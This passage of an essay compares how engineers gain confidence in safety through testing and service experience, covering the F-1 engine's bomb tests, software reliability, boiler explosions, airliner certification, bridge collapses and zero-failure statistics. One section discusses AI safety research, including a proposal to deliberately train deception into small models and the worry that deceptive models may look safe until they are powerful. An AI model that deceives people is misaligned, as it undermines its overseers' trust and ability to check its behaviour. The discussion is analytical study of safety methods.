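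The F-1 rocket engine suffered from *combustion instability*. When the pressure rises at some point in the chamber, the spray there may burn faster and raise it further. If the timing matches one of the chamber's natural frequencies, a small disturbance grows into a violent wave. In the F-1, the wave usually ran round the chamber about 500 times a second. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that instability appeared spontaneously 20 times in 44 early injector tests in 1959 and 1960, with pressure swings well above the average chamber pressure. On 28 June 1962 it destroyed a complete engine. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* records ten more episodes of instability, two of which destroyed the engine, and notes that NASA had no other way of getting to the moon.

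In October 1962 NASA and Rocketdyne, the engine's builder, started an all-out effort called Project First. An engine might run smoothly many times before combustion instability destroyed it, so the engineers provoked the instability deliberately. They mounted a bomb on the side of the chamber, with 13.5 grains of explosive (less than a gram) in a protective case, and set it off within about a second of the engine reaching full power. The blast produced a pressure disturbance roughly as large as the average chamber pressure, and the engineers measured how long the chamber took to settle.

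The engineers began with their three most promising injectors. In all three, once an oscillation started, it lasted until somebody cut off the propellants. In one, which had a flat face, the pressure swings reached about 150 per cent of the average pressure. Adding baffles, low metal walls that divided the face into 13 compartments, reduced the swings to about 65 per cent. But the baffled injector went unstable by itself more often. The engineers kept the baffles because the weaker oscillations were less likely to wreck the engine, and then began changing almost everything else.

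Oefelein and Yang's figures show how much some of the changes achieved. All of these injectors had baffles.

| Change | Average settling time before | Average settling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel holes widened from 4.22 to 5.79 mm | did not settle | 183 ms |
| Fuel jets re-angled to meet further from the plate, and holes widened again | 183 ms | 27 ms |
| Outermost jets removed, leaving a wider gap at the chamber wall | 165 ms | 7 ms |
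| Oxygen jets beside the baffles turned away from them | about 60 ms | under 13 ms |

The second row combines two changes. When the fuel entered at its original, higher speed, the new angle alone turned an injector that never settled into one that settled in 149 milliseconds on average. Variables also interacted. With wide fuel holes, an extra fuel ring that increased the pressure drop across the injector cut the settling time from 108 to 40 milliseconds, but with narrow holes, an injector with the extra ring failed to recover in either of its two tests.

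The wider gap at the wall made the instability die out quickly but wasted too much propellant, so the engineers rejected it. Some repairs caused new faults. Injectors with wider fuel holes recovered from the bomb, but the pressure then surged again at irregular intervals. The engineers traced most of this surging to the excess fuel they sprayed along the chamber wall to cool it. Cutting that fuel from 10.9 to 4.6 per cent of the supply reduced the surges and made the engine more efficient. Later changes to the oxygen jets caused a faint 500-cycle "buzz", which the engineers reduced but never fully explained.

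The engineers required every disturbance in the flight engine to die out within 45 milliseconds, or about 22 turns of the wave round the chamber. The final injector met that limit consistently. The team also ran the engine away from its normal setting, at thrusts from 1.2 to 1.8 million pounds and with different proportions of fuel and oxygen. In September 1966 the engine qualified for flights with crews. By then the engineers had tried 14 basic injector patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles. Development took about 3,200 full-scale tests, roughly 2,000 of them in Project First. Thirteen Saturn V rockets flew with a total of 65 of these engines, and none of the engines suffered the instability.

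This example strongly supports relying on tests, though theory played a part. The engineers knew from acoustics what sort of wave they had to suppress. Experiments on small motors at Princeton had suggested that burning too close to the injector strengthened the wave. That gave the engineers a reason to widen the fuel holes, since larger drops burn further downstream. Measurements of the spray suggested the new angle. Theory of this kind produced ideas worth trying, but the engineers could not use it to predict which would work in a chamber that size. They never established exactly why the baffles worked. No flat-faced injector ever recovered from a bomb, whatever its pattern, yet there was no consistent relation between the number of compartments and the settling time. As late as 1993, Oefelein and Yang still considered records of full-scale tests the best source of information for designers.

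Bomb testing also depended on a test-selection hypothesis, that an engine able to absorb a large artificial disturbance would absorb the smaller ones that arose in flight. Nobody could prove this, but it was a better assumption than that an engine with no failures on record would stay stable. A preliminary version of the injector ran for 11,040 seconds without going unstable on its own, yet it did not reliably recover from a bomb. Engineers who had seen only the failure-free record would have been much more confident in the injector than those who had seen the bomb tests.

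The programme could not reproduce the rest of the rocket. In April 1968, on the second Saturn V flight, the first-stage engines and the rocket's structure began to shake each other lengthwise about five times a second. A single engine bolted to a test stand cannot produce this vibration, no matter how many bombs engineers set off inside it. NASA fixed the problem with a small change to the oxygen feed, and astronauts rode the next Saturn V. The episode fits the empiricist's account of how engineers learn, but it also exposed a condition that 3,200 tests had not covered.

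### Why software worked better than predicted

By the 1990s large programs were running telephone exchanges and aircraft, though hardly anyone had proved any of them correct. Computer scientists had had strong reasons to expect testing to fail, since there were too many possible inputs to test and, as Dijkstra had remarked, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Tony Hoare, who had spent much of his career developing methods for proving programs correct, tried to explain this reliability in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He cites an analysis by Donald MacKenzie of several thousand deaths connected with dependence on computers, in which software errors accounted for only about ten, most of them from wrong radiation doses given to cancer patients.

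Hoare's explanation begins with management, which had learned to make programmers defend each stage of a design to experienced colleagues before starting the next. Testing also helped, in a way that Dijkstra's remark does not cover. When a product fails a test in a well-run factory, managers reject it and also look for what went wrong on the production line. Similarly, Hoare thought the main value of software tests was that they expose weaknesses in programmers' methods and skills. When a team's programs routinely pass severe tests at the first attempt, that is evidence about its next program too.

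Many programmers, however, just fix the bug and carry on. Hoare compares this to swatting the mosquitoes that bite without draining the swamp, which ought to be hopeless. It works for software because bugs seem to come in two kinds. Some cause failures right away, so programmers find and fix them. The others rarely cause failures, and people can tolerate enormous numbers of them.

Hoare gives a rough calculation for a mature system. Suppose that a typical newly found error would be expected to cause trouble again only after 5,000 years, and that users find a hundred such errors a year. The program must then contain about half a million of them. If programmers corrected every error found and added no new ones, they would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of them. He concludes that beyond a certain point both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving such errors alone.

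The remaining errors rarely cause failures because people use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways, which exercise only a tiny part of what the code can do. Hoare reports that less than 20 per cent of the code in a large system may ever run in normal testing and operation. Engineers also build in protection against the errors they miss. Telephone exchanges run programs that check the system's records and reset any that look suspicious, and these programs have lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Losing a few records does little harm in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not recommend the technique for air traffic control.

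This explains very well why programs are reliable in familiar use, but it gives little reassurance about new conditions. If half a million errors are harmless only because nobody triggers them, a change in how people use the program may trigger some. Hoare notes that the error rate rises sharply when a supplier delivers a new version. He also sees a role for theory. He argues that researchers' attempts to prove programs correct had shaped the languages and habits of people who never proved anything. In the 1960s, Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that programmers could do without the "jumps" that made code so hard to follow. Hoare says this theorem persuaded IBM's senior managers to ban jumps as company policy. He thought that good practice ran about twenty years behind the theory it depended on.

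Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had already argued in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994) that accidents had been few because engineers had been cautious about letting computers control dangerous equipment. If she is right, Hoare's count of ten deaths is low partly because people had seldom trusted software with their lives. She expected this caution to weaken as the economic benefits of computer control became clearer, and she looked to the history of steam engines for what might follow.

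### What high-pressure steam cost

In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. He responded by fitting later boilers with a second safety valve that the operator could not reach and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low. His engines became safer, but failure and repair went much less smoothly across the industry. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 boiler explosions on American steamboats since 1816 had killed more than 2,500 people.

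Leveson points out that engineers of the period quickly learned how steam behaves in the cylinder and how strong the engine's materials were. They understood much less about how pressure built up in boilers, what corrosion did to them, and why they exploded. She thinks inventors often get ahead of the science and engineering knowledge behind their inventions, and that accidents increase until that knowledge catches up.

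People learned little from decades of boiler explosions, while the F-1's engineers solved their problem in four years. One reason is that an exploding boiler destroys most of the evidence and often kills the witnesses. Survivors could blame low water, a careless engineer, bad iron or too much pressure. Some experts believed that the water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. An owner who acted on the wrong explanation might not discover his mistake until another explosion years later. The F-1 team could test a change by setting off the bomb and timing the result, and could find out within days whether the change had helped.

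In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, began to investigate boiler explosions, and the US Treasury gave it money for apparatus. Its committee built small boilers and tested the rival explanations. It found no support for the hydrogen theory. Another popular theory held that water thrown into very hot steam would flash and burst the boiler, but when the committee tried this, the pressure fell. The committee also showed that an ordinary, gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently. It found that gauge cocks, the small taps engineers opened to judge the water level, were misleading, and it measured how the strength of boiler iron changed with heat.

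Both sides can cite the Franklin Institute's experiments. The theory-first side can say that boilers became safer only after somebody found out why they exploded. Empiricists can answer that the committee found out by experiment, and that the ideas it disproved came from people who had reasoned without experiments. In that respect, the steamboat explosions are evidence against learning from accidents with passengers on board, and the Franklin Institute's work shows that owners and builders could have run experiments much sooner.

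Knowledge did not protect people from boiler explosions until a law enforced it. In 1838 Congress required boiler inspections but set no real standard for inspectors to apply, and the explosions continued. The Steamboat Act of 1852 required regular pressure tests, limited working pressures, licensed engineers and created a federal inspection service. But *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers on the western rivers turned against the Evans patent safety guard, a device the Treasury had introduced, and treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology. Evidently, experts could design a safety device on scientific principles and still misjudge how well it would work on a boat in service.

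### Empiricism in AI safety

The best-known statement of this view in AI safety is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains the research strategy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It argues that rapid progress in science and engineering needs close contact with the object of study. There are too many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and safety techniques for anyone to search through "from the armchair alone". Researchers who try can easily fixate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. In Anthropic's view, researchers should expect to develop safety methods by trial and error, and be ready to drop their plans as they learn.

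Engineering has plenty of historical examples of the two armchair errors, though Anthropic gives none. People who blamed boiler explosions on hydrogen were worrying about a problem that never arose. The engineers who filled an Apollo tank with methanol missed a large problem that did arise. These examples show that intelligent people with relevant knowledge make both errors and that experiments can correct them, but not that AI theorists are making such errors now.

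The position leaves room for theory. Anthropic says that theoretical and conceptual work has a place, and that good experiments often improve it. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the company was also trying to work out the algorithms inside its models, so that researchers could inspect a model much as programmers review code. He was describing an attempt to obtain a theory by experiment. OpenAI was blunter in 2025, writing that it treats safety as a science and learns from releasing systems step by step rather than from theoretical principles alone.

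Anthropic's most contested conclusion is that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Anthropic argues that some serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. The argument for prototypes applies here too, because a small model may lack whatever causes the failure. But somebody has to build a dangerous system before anyone can study it this way. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and says that safety research must not end up speeding the release of dangerous technology.

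Kaplan's statement describes one way to reduce that risk. Researchers would deliberately train harmful traits such as deception into small models, too weak to be dangerous, and study them in isolation. They would then measure how the traits vary with model size, hoping to anticipate when a dangerous trait might suddenly emerge. This approach would provoke failures on purpose, as the F-1 tests did with a bomb, and record how results vary, as Durand and Lesley did in their tables.

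The proposal requires more of both methods than the engineers did. Durand and Lesley's designers mostly interpolated between measured values, and they had a similarity law for scaling from model to aircraft. To predict how an AI system larger than any yet built will behave, researchers have to extrapolate beyond their measurements. They have "scaling laws", which relate a model's general performance to its size, its data and the computation used to train it, but these do not predict whether a larger model will deceive people. Anthropic itself argues that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. That is as good a reason to distrust forecasts made from small models as it is to study large ones.

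Another advantage of the bomb was that engineers could set it off in the engine they meant to fly, so they did not have to assume that a small chamber would respond like a large one. By contrast, a model that researchers have trained to deceive is a different system from the one they intend to release, and it may deceive in different ways or for different reasons than a model that learned to deceive without anyone noticing.

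Anthropic's method would be weakest if AI safety turned out to be practically unsolvable. Anthropic acknowledges that in this case everything might look fine until very powerful systems exist. Researchers should therefore expect good results from today's models whether the problem is easy or hopeless. Anthropic's response is to act as though the hopeless case is still possible until it has sufficient evidence otherwise, but by its own reasoning, the good behaviour of weaker systems cannot be that evidence.

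## The case for small changes and long service

Before an airliner may carry passengers in the United States, its maker has to show that each safety-critical system will run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. One test of that length would take over 114,000 years. Calculation alone can't establish the figure either, because its inputs come from tests. But airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for much of every day, so people can check the predictions against the record. Airliners seem to meet the standard, since technical faults cause crashes about as rarely as the regulators expected.

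The sociologist John Downer set out this puzzle in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) and later wrote a book about it, *Rational Accidents* (2024). He thinks the missing knowledge comes from decades of service by very similar aircraft.

Engineers calculate the billion-hour figure by testing parts and multiplying their failure probabilities. If a part has one chance in 10,000 of failing during some period, and a second part can do the same job, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million, provided that the failures are independent. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both parts, the chance that both fail is about one in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure. For example, a flock of birds can hit both engines at once.

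### Bird-strike tests

Engineers test whether a jet engine can survive bird strikes by bolting it to an outdoor stand, running it at full climbing power and firing dead birds into it from a cannon. Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, describes the tests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required at the time. Engineers had to fire one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight birds of a pound and a half each, and a volley of sixteen three-ounce birds. The single large bird was allowed to stop the engine, but not to start a fire, send fragments through the casing or prevent a safe shutdown. After the smaller birds, the engine had to keep at least three-quarters of its power.

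The FAA wanted freshly killed birds, since frozen ones may contain ice or have dried out. But it specified their weight and not their species, so testers could use chickens, which are cheap but rarely hit engines in flight. Engineers have found that small differences in a bird's volume or density can greatly change the damage. The tests used volleys of sixteen small birds, but real flocks can be much larger. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The tests included no volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks. In January 2009, Canada geese disabled US Airways Flight 1549 soon after take-off, and its pilots had to land in the Hudson River.

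Engineers could test denser birds and larger flocks, but they would then have to assume that other differences did not matter, such as the wear on an engine that has been in service for years. They could test a worn engine too, but that test would require further assumptions. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, argues that this process has no end, because the factors that might matter are potentially infinite and testers can control only some of them. Unlike the theory-first side, he does not think theory can settle which factors matter, since people check theories with tests that have the same problem.

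Vincenti and another historian of technology, Edward Constant, answer such doubts by pointing out that engineers want things that work, not certainty, and that most of their products do work. Downer accepts this for ordinary products but argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that extreme reliability is a different problem. To build something that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate whatever goes wrong about that often. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also anticipate things ten times rarer, and reaching a billion hours takes four more such steps. A small doubt about chickens that hardly matters at 10,000 hours may decide the result at a billion.

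This is a strong argument against predicting extreme reliability from tests. Downer also concludes that engineers should be unable to build extremely reliable systems, because they would have to identify the same weaknesses. That conclusion is less secure, because a generous margin of strength can protect a structure from a load that nobody thought of, even if nobody can prove how well.

### Stable designs and large fleets

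According to Downer, the FAA assesses new aircraft more simply than its paperwork suggests. It looks at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfies itself that the design changes will not reduce reliability, and expects the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones.

This works only if designs change slowly. Airlines stood to save a lot of weight, and therefore fuel, with electronic flight controls and composite materials, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. A large fleet also helps, because it meets rare combinations of circumstances that nobody would have put in a test. Even so, 5,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 55 years to log a billion hours. Regulators therefore often have to pool the records of several types, which they can do only if the types are alike.

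Investigators then have to find out why things failed, and sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for wreckage. Their findings can be very specific, such as how metal cracks around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. If a manufacturer changes the arrangement, the lesson may no longer apply. Making aircraft safer requires investigation, but a regulator who only wants to predict how safe the next one will be can rely on a good record and a similar design.

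When Rocketdyne's engineers fixed the F-1 engine by testing and repair, they knew which failure they were looking for and could provoke it with a bomb. Airlines, by contrast, are carrying passengers when they discover failures that nobody thought to provoke.

If Downer is right, the success of airliners does not carry over to technologies with few copies or radical designs. Concorde had a radical design, and only 14 entered service. In 27 years they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in the crash near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One accident is weak evidence for an accident rate, because it could easily have happened much later or not at all. Even without the crash, though, Concorde's record would not have shown that the aircraft met the usual standard.

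Nuclear reactors are a more important case. About 400 were running in 2011. If all of them had run without an accident since the mid-1950s, they would have logged roughly 200 million hours. They also differ in type and generation, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants were different. Downer points out that if those differences make an accident at one plant irrelevant to the others, its years of safe running are also irrelevant to the others.

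### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot length of its cabin roof tore away. The pilots managed to land. Flight attendant Clarabelle Lansing died, and 65 other people were injured.

Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to tear safely. Metal straps divided it into panels ten inches square, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn and open a flap, which would let the air out without weakening the rest. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing tested this design. Its engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. To test for fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, they pressurised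 and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was meant to last, and found no major cracks.

The fatigue test relied on the test-selection hypothesis that a fuselage's condition depends on how many times it has been pressurised. But Aloha's aircraft was also 19 years old, it flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between its metal sheets had not bonded properly. Salt water got between the sheets and corroded them, forcing them apart and straining the rivets. Small cracks then grew from many of the rivet holes in a single row. Engineers knew about such cracks, but thought that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between inspections. They had missed that neighbouring cracks could suddenly join into one too long for the straps to stop.

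Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, an accident caused by a reasonable but false belief about a technology. He contrasts it with sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several small, familiar faults combine by chance. The same combination is unlikely to recur, and engineers learn little from it because they already knew about each fault. But an epistemic accident is likely to recur in similar aircraft until somebody finds the false belief, which engineers can then correct everywhere. Downer expects more of these accidents in innovative designs, where people have had less chance to find out which of their beliefs are wrong.

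Some would say the Aloha accident was foreseeable. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance, and the industry already knew that flaws in some early 737s made their skin crack. Downer replies that such signs look like warnings only in hindsight, and that Aloha said it had followed the FAA's rules. No sharp line separates reasonable mistakes from careless ones, so people can disagree about which accidents belong in his category.

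The accident also shows a limit of service experience. The 737 was a common aircraft with a long record, but the oldest aircraft of any type are always reaching ages that no others of that type have reached. Their age is a new condition even if nobody changes the design.

### How regulators limit novelty

Aircraft rules contain much of what engineers have learned from earlier aircraft, so they may not cover a feature that no earlier aircraft had. Under US regulations (14 CFR 21.16), the FAA must write *special conditions* for an aircraft, engine or propeller if it finds its standards inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature". These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules.

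The procedure separates new features from familiar parts, and past service can still count as evidence for the familiar parts. But the procedure can't supply experience of the new feature. Officials have to work out in advance how the feature could fail and what the maker should do about it. They did this for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, two of which overheated badly within 18 months of the aircraft's entry into service.

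The FAA relied on service more directly when it decided how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from an airport. From 1953 the general limit was 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. In 1985 the FAA began to approve some aircraft and airlines for 120 minutes, and in 1988 it issued guidance that allowed for approvals of up to 180. Under that guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could go to 120 minutes, and another year at 120 before it could go to 180. For the longer limit, engines of that type also had to have a worldwide record of no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 hours.

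At that rate, the chance that one of two engines shuts down during an eight-hour flight is 16 in 50,000. The chance that the other stops during the three hours it takes to reach an airport is 3 in 50,000. Multiplying the two gives about one flight in 52 million.

The figure again assumes that the engines fail independently, and a long record of single shutdowns does little to confirm this. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can cause both to stop. The rules for these flights therefore restrict work by the same person on both engines during one visit. This restriction is based on a simple causal idea about how two failures might be linked, so even here service experience was not enough by itself.

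### When small steps add up

Bridge builders have also made gradual changes to designs with good records, and some of their bridges have fallen down. In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they concluded that the engineers behind several famous collapses, including those of the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges, had followed accepted practice but unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". In each case, an effect that was too small to matter in early bridges of that kind became large enough to destroy a bridge as designs grew.

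An invented example shows how this can happen without any one step looking dangerous. Suppose an effect uses up 2 per cent of a bridge's safety margin and grows with the fourth power of the bridge's length, as the sag of an evenly loaded beam does if its cross-section stays the same. Each new bridge is 10 per cent longer than the last, so the effect grows by 46 per cent each time. After ten steps it takes up about 90 per cent of the margin, and the bridge still stands. In the next bridge the effect exceeds the margin and the bridge falls, even though all the earlier ones stood and the last was only slightly shorter.

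The Dee Bridge is close to this pattern. In the 1840s British railway engineers crossed wider gaps by joining cast-iron beams end to end and adding wrought-iron ties for extra safety. The Dee's spans, at nearly 100 feet, were the longest of the type. Henry Petroski, in *American Scientist* (2004), cites a historian's account that the inspector who passed the bridge in 1846 disliked the design and virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed the next year. The ties had been adding to the compression and bending in the beams, which buckled sideways.

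The Tay and Quebec collapses are less clear examples. The Tay Bridge blew down in 1879. Its engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force it might have met, but none of its spans was longer than those already in use. The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, collapsed during construction in 1907 when its compression members buckled, killing 75 workers. Its design went beyond those of earlier bridges, but a royal commission also found that the work was badly organised, and the chief consulting engineer had never visited the site.

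The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. Its main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the George Washington Bridge's ratio, and its deck weighed under 6,000 pounds per foot, against the George Washington's 31,000. An engineer comparing only lengths would have thought it safely within experience, because its main span was 2,800 feet and the George Washington's was 3,500. In the nineteenth century John Roebling studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed, and stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal cables. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left out the trusses and cables.

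The deck moved up and down in the wind from early on. According to Vice's *The Myth of Galloping Gertie*, nobody was sure why, and the state hired an engineering professor to find a way to stop it. On 7 November, in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, the deck began to twist, and about an hour later it broke up.

enDAQ's *Bridge Introduction* attributes the collapse to self-excited vibration. The wind supplied steady energy, and the deck's own movement set the timing. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushed it further in the direction it was already turning. People often explain the collapse as simple resonance, in which an outside force keeps arriving at the structure's natural frequency, as when someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. Wind does shed regular eddies as it passes a bridge, but for a deck of this depth and at this wind speed they would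 have formed about once a second, while the deck twisted about once every five seconds.

If $\theta$ is the angle of twist, a simplified equation for the motion is

$$I\ddot\theta+\big(c-a(U)\big)\dot\theta+k\theta=0.$$

Here $I$ is the deck's inertia, $k$ is its stiffness, $c$ is the damping that removes energy from the motion, and $a(U)$ is the push the motion gets from a wind of speed $U$. Any twist dies away while $c$ is larger than $a(U)$, but even the smallest twist grows once the wind is strong enough to make $a(U)$ larger. The equation has no regular outside force on the right-hand side, which simple resonance would need.

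A heavy, stiff deck is unlikely to meet a wind above the critical speed at which twisting begins. As designers made decks lighter and narrower, that speed fell, but a deck could still show no sign of twisting until the wind at its site exceeded it. Several other bridges had moved in the wind during the 1930s, and Sibly and Walker counted these movements as warnings. But months of mostly vertical motion had done the Tacoma bridge little harm, so someone relying on that record could have thought the motion was merely unpleasant.

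Tacoma was a large change in weight and width, as those who trust small changes can point out, but its length was unremarkable. Engineers have to know that stiffness matters in wind before they can tell which comparison to use. Aircraft regulators face the same problem. Downer admits that they can demand more scrutiny of new designs than of "light modifications", but says they can never perfectly define a light modification. Keeping changes small therefore reduces the theory engineers need, but they still need enough to recognise a small change.

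A special test does not always solve this problem. In 1999 engineers tested a new footbridge in Paris, the Passerelle Solferino, before it opened by having 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations. It still swayed sideways on its opening day. London's Millennium Bridge also swayed sideways when it opened in 2000, and it closed after three days. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and when the deck moved they fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

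Sibly and Walker had noticed that a major bridge failure occurred about every 30 years, and Petroski fits these footbridges into that pattern. One suggested reason is that a new generation of engineers forgets the limits of the methods it inherits. This is plausible, but the evidence for a regular cycle is thin. Petroski had thought cable-stayed bridges were the most likely type to fail around 2000, but none did. Sibly and Walker also studied bridges that had collapsed, so their work does not show how often engineers extend a design gradually without harm.

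### Approving the first generation

Every well-tried design was once new. If only service can show that a system is safe enough, nobody had good grounds for approving the first design, and no later one could have built up a service record.

The best reply is that the first generation of aircraft did not have to meet today's standard. Early aircraft were dangerous, and civil aviation learned from accidents that killed thousands of people. As Downer reports, the head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". Armed forces still accept more risk than airlines, so civil manufacturers can learn how new technology performs in military aircraft before they adopt it. Regulators can also approve a limited use first and extend it as the service record grows, which the FAA did with twin-engined airliners.

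Tests can shorten the wait if earlier service has shown what to test. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport before it had carried a paying passenger. Boeing had to show how it had dealt with faults found on its earlier aircraft, and to run the engines through 3,000 simulated flights. The 777 was a new type, but engineers had a long list of things that had gone wrong with other twin-engined airliners.

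This reply is weakest where even the first small version could cause a disaster, or where too few copies will ever exist to build up a record. For reactors, Downer suggests giving up the idea that a calculation can show a meltdown is too unlikely to plan for. A 1957 US study examined the consequences of a major accident, but regulators largely stopped considering them after a 1975 study put the chance of such an accident extremely low. Downer would have regulators consider them again, which might change how far evacuation plans reach and whether operators should build several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others.

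## How much a record without failures can prove

The software that protects a nuclear reactor has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Suppose a regulator will accept one failure for every 10,000 times a shutdown is needed, and the software has passed every test so far. Elementary probability gives the number of passed tests that would be enough to show that the software meets this standard.

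If the software fails on any one demand with probability $p$, and the demands are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without failing is $(1-p)^n$. When that chance is 5 per cent, software this unreliable would fail at least once in 19 such tests out of 20. Solving for $n$ gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. An engineer therefore needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below $p$.

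Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or 3 times 10,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the multiplier rises to 4.6 and the test to 46,000 demands. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after regulators had licensed it. The tests before licensing were intensive but did not represent the demands of real operation, so nobody could apply the rule to them. The experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required.

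For a system that runs continuously, the record is measured in hours instead of demands. Showing that an airliner's flight controls fail less than once in a billion hours would require running one copy for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

Here, "95 per cent confident" means that a system worse than $p$ would probably have failed the test. The probability that this system is better than $p$ need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good before anyone tested it.

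The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers who want to "put in the numbers" from a product's history and declare it safe. In their example, a client has logged 100 million hours on an operating system without a failure of the function he needs. He can't conclude that the function fails at most once in ten million hours, even though his record is ten times that long, because the system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started. A single trial is therefore the whole sequence of inputs between start-up and shut-down, including their timing. Such a sequence will almost certainly never occur again, and the client can't show that future sequences will resemble the old ones. Reactor protection software is much easier to assess because it can return to the same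 starting state after each demand.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that somebody notices every failure, that the failure probability stays constant, and that future use has exactly the same mix of inputs as the record. They describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Another million hours of operation with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence.

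### A million years on test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to measure the reliability that aircraft need. They required that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A system that only just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers can expect to test for that long before the first failure, though they can divide the hours among several copies of the system.

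| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even these times are too short for a firm conclusion, because an estimate based on a single failure has a large margin of error.

An engineer might object that testing in practice includes repairing each fault found, which improves the program. Statisticians extrapolate this improvement with *reliability growth models*. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of the programs, A1, failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first repair, 11 per cent after the second, and fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. In the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter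 of its previous value.

At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement allows about three failures in $10^{15}$ inputs. If the trend continued, A1 would reach that level after 23 repairs. But the engineers would have to find the 23rd fault before repairing it, and by then the program would fail only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

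Littlewood shows the same diminishing returns from testing in a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing and repair, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, it was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long. As in Hoare's account, programmers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less.

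He thinks a more serious objection for safety is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, about which the record from before the repair gives no information. A cautious assessor would treat the repaired program as new and start counting again from zero. The F-1's engineers could start again because they could use a bomb to provoke the fault, but programmers have no similar way to provoke a fault they have never seen.

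Engineers can also try to avoid the long wait by installing three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, any two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can test whether the failures are independent. If two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system is a thousand times worse than calculated, yet a century of testing would probably not produce one joint failure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone.

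### Systems that are easy to test

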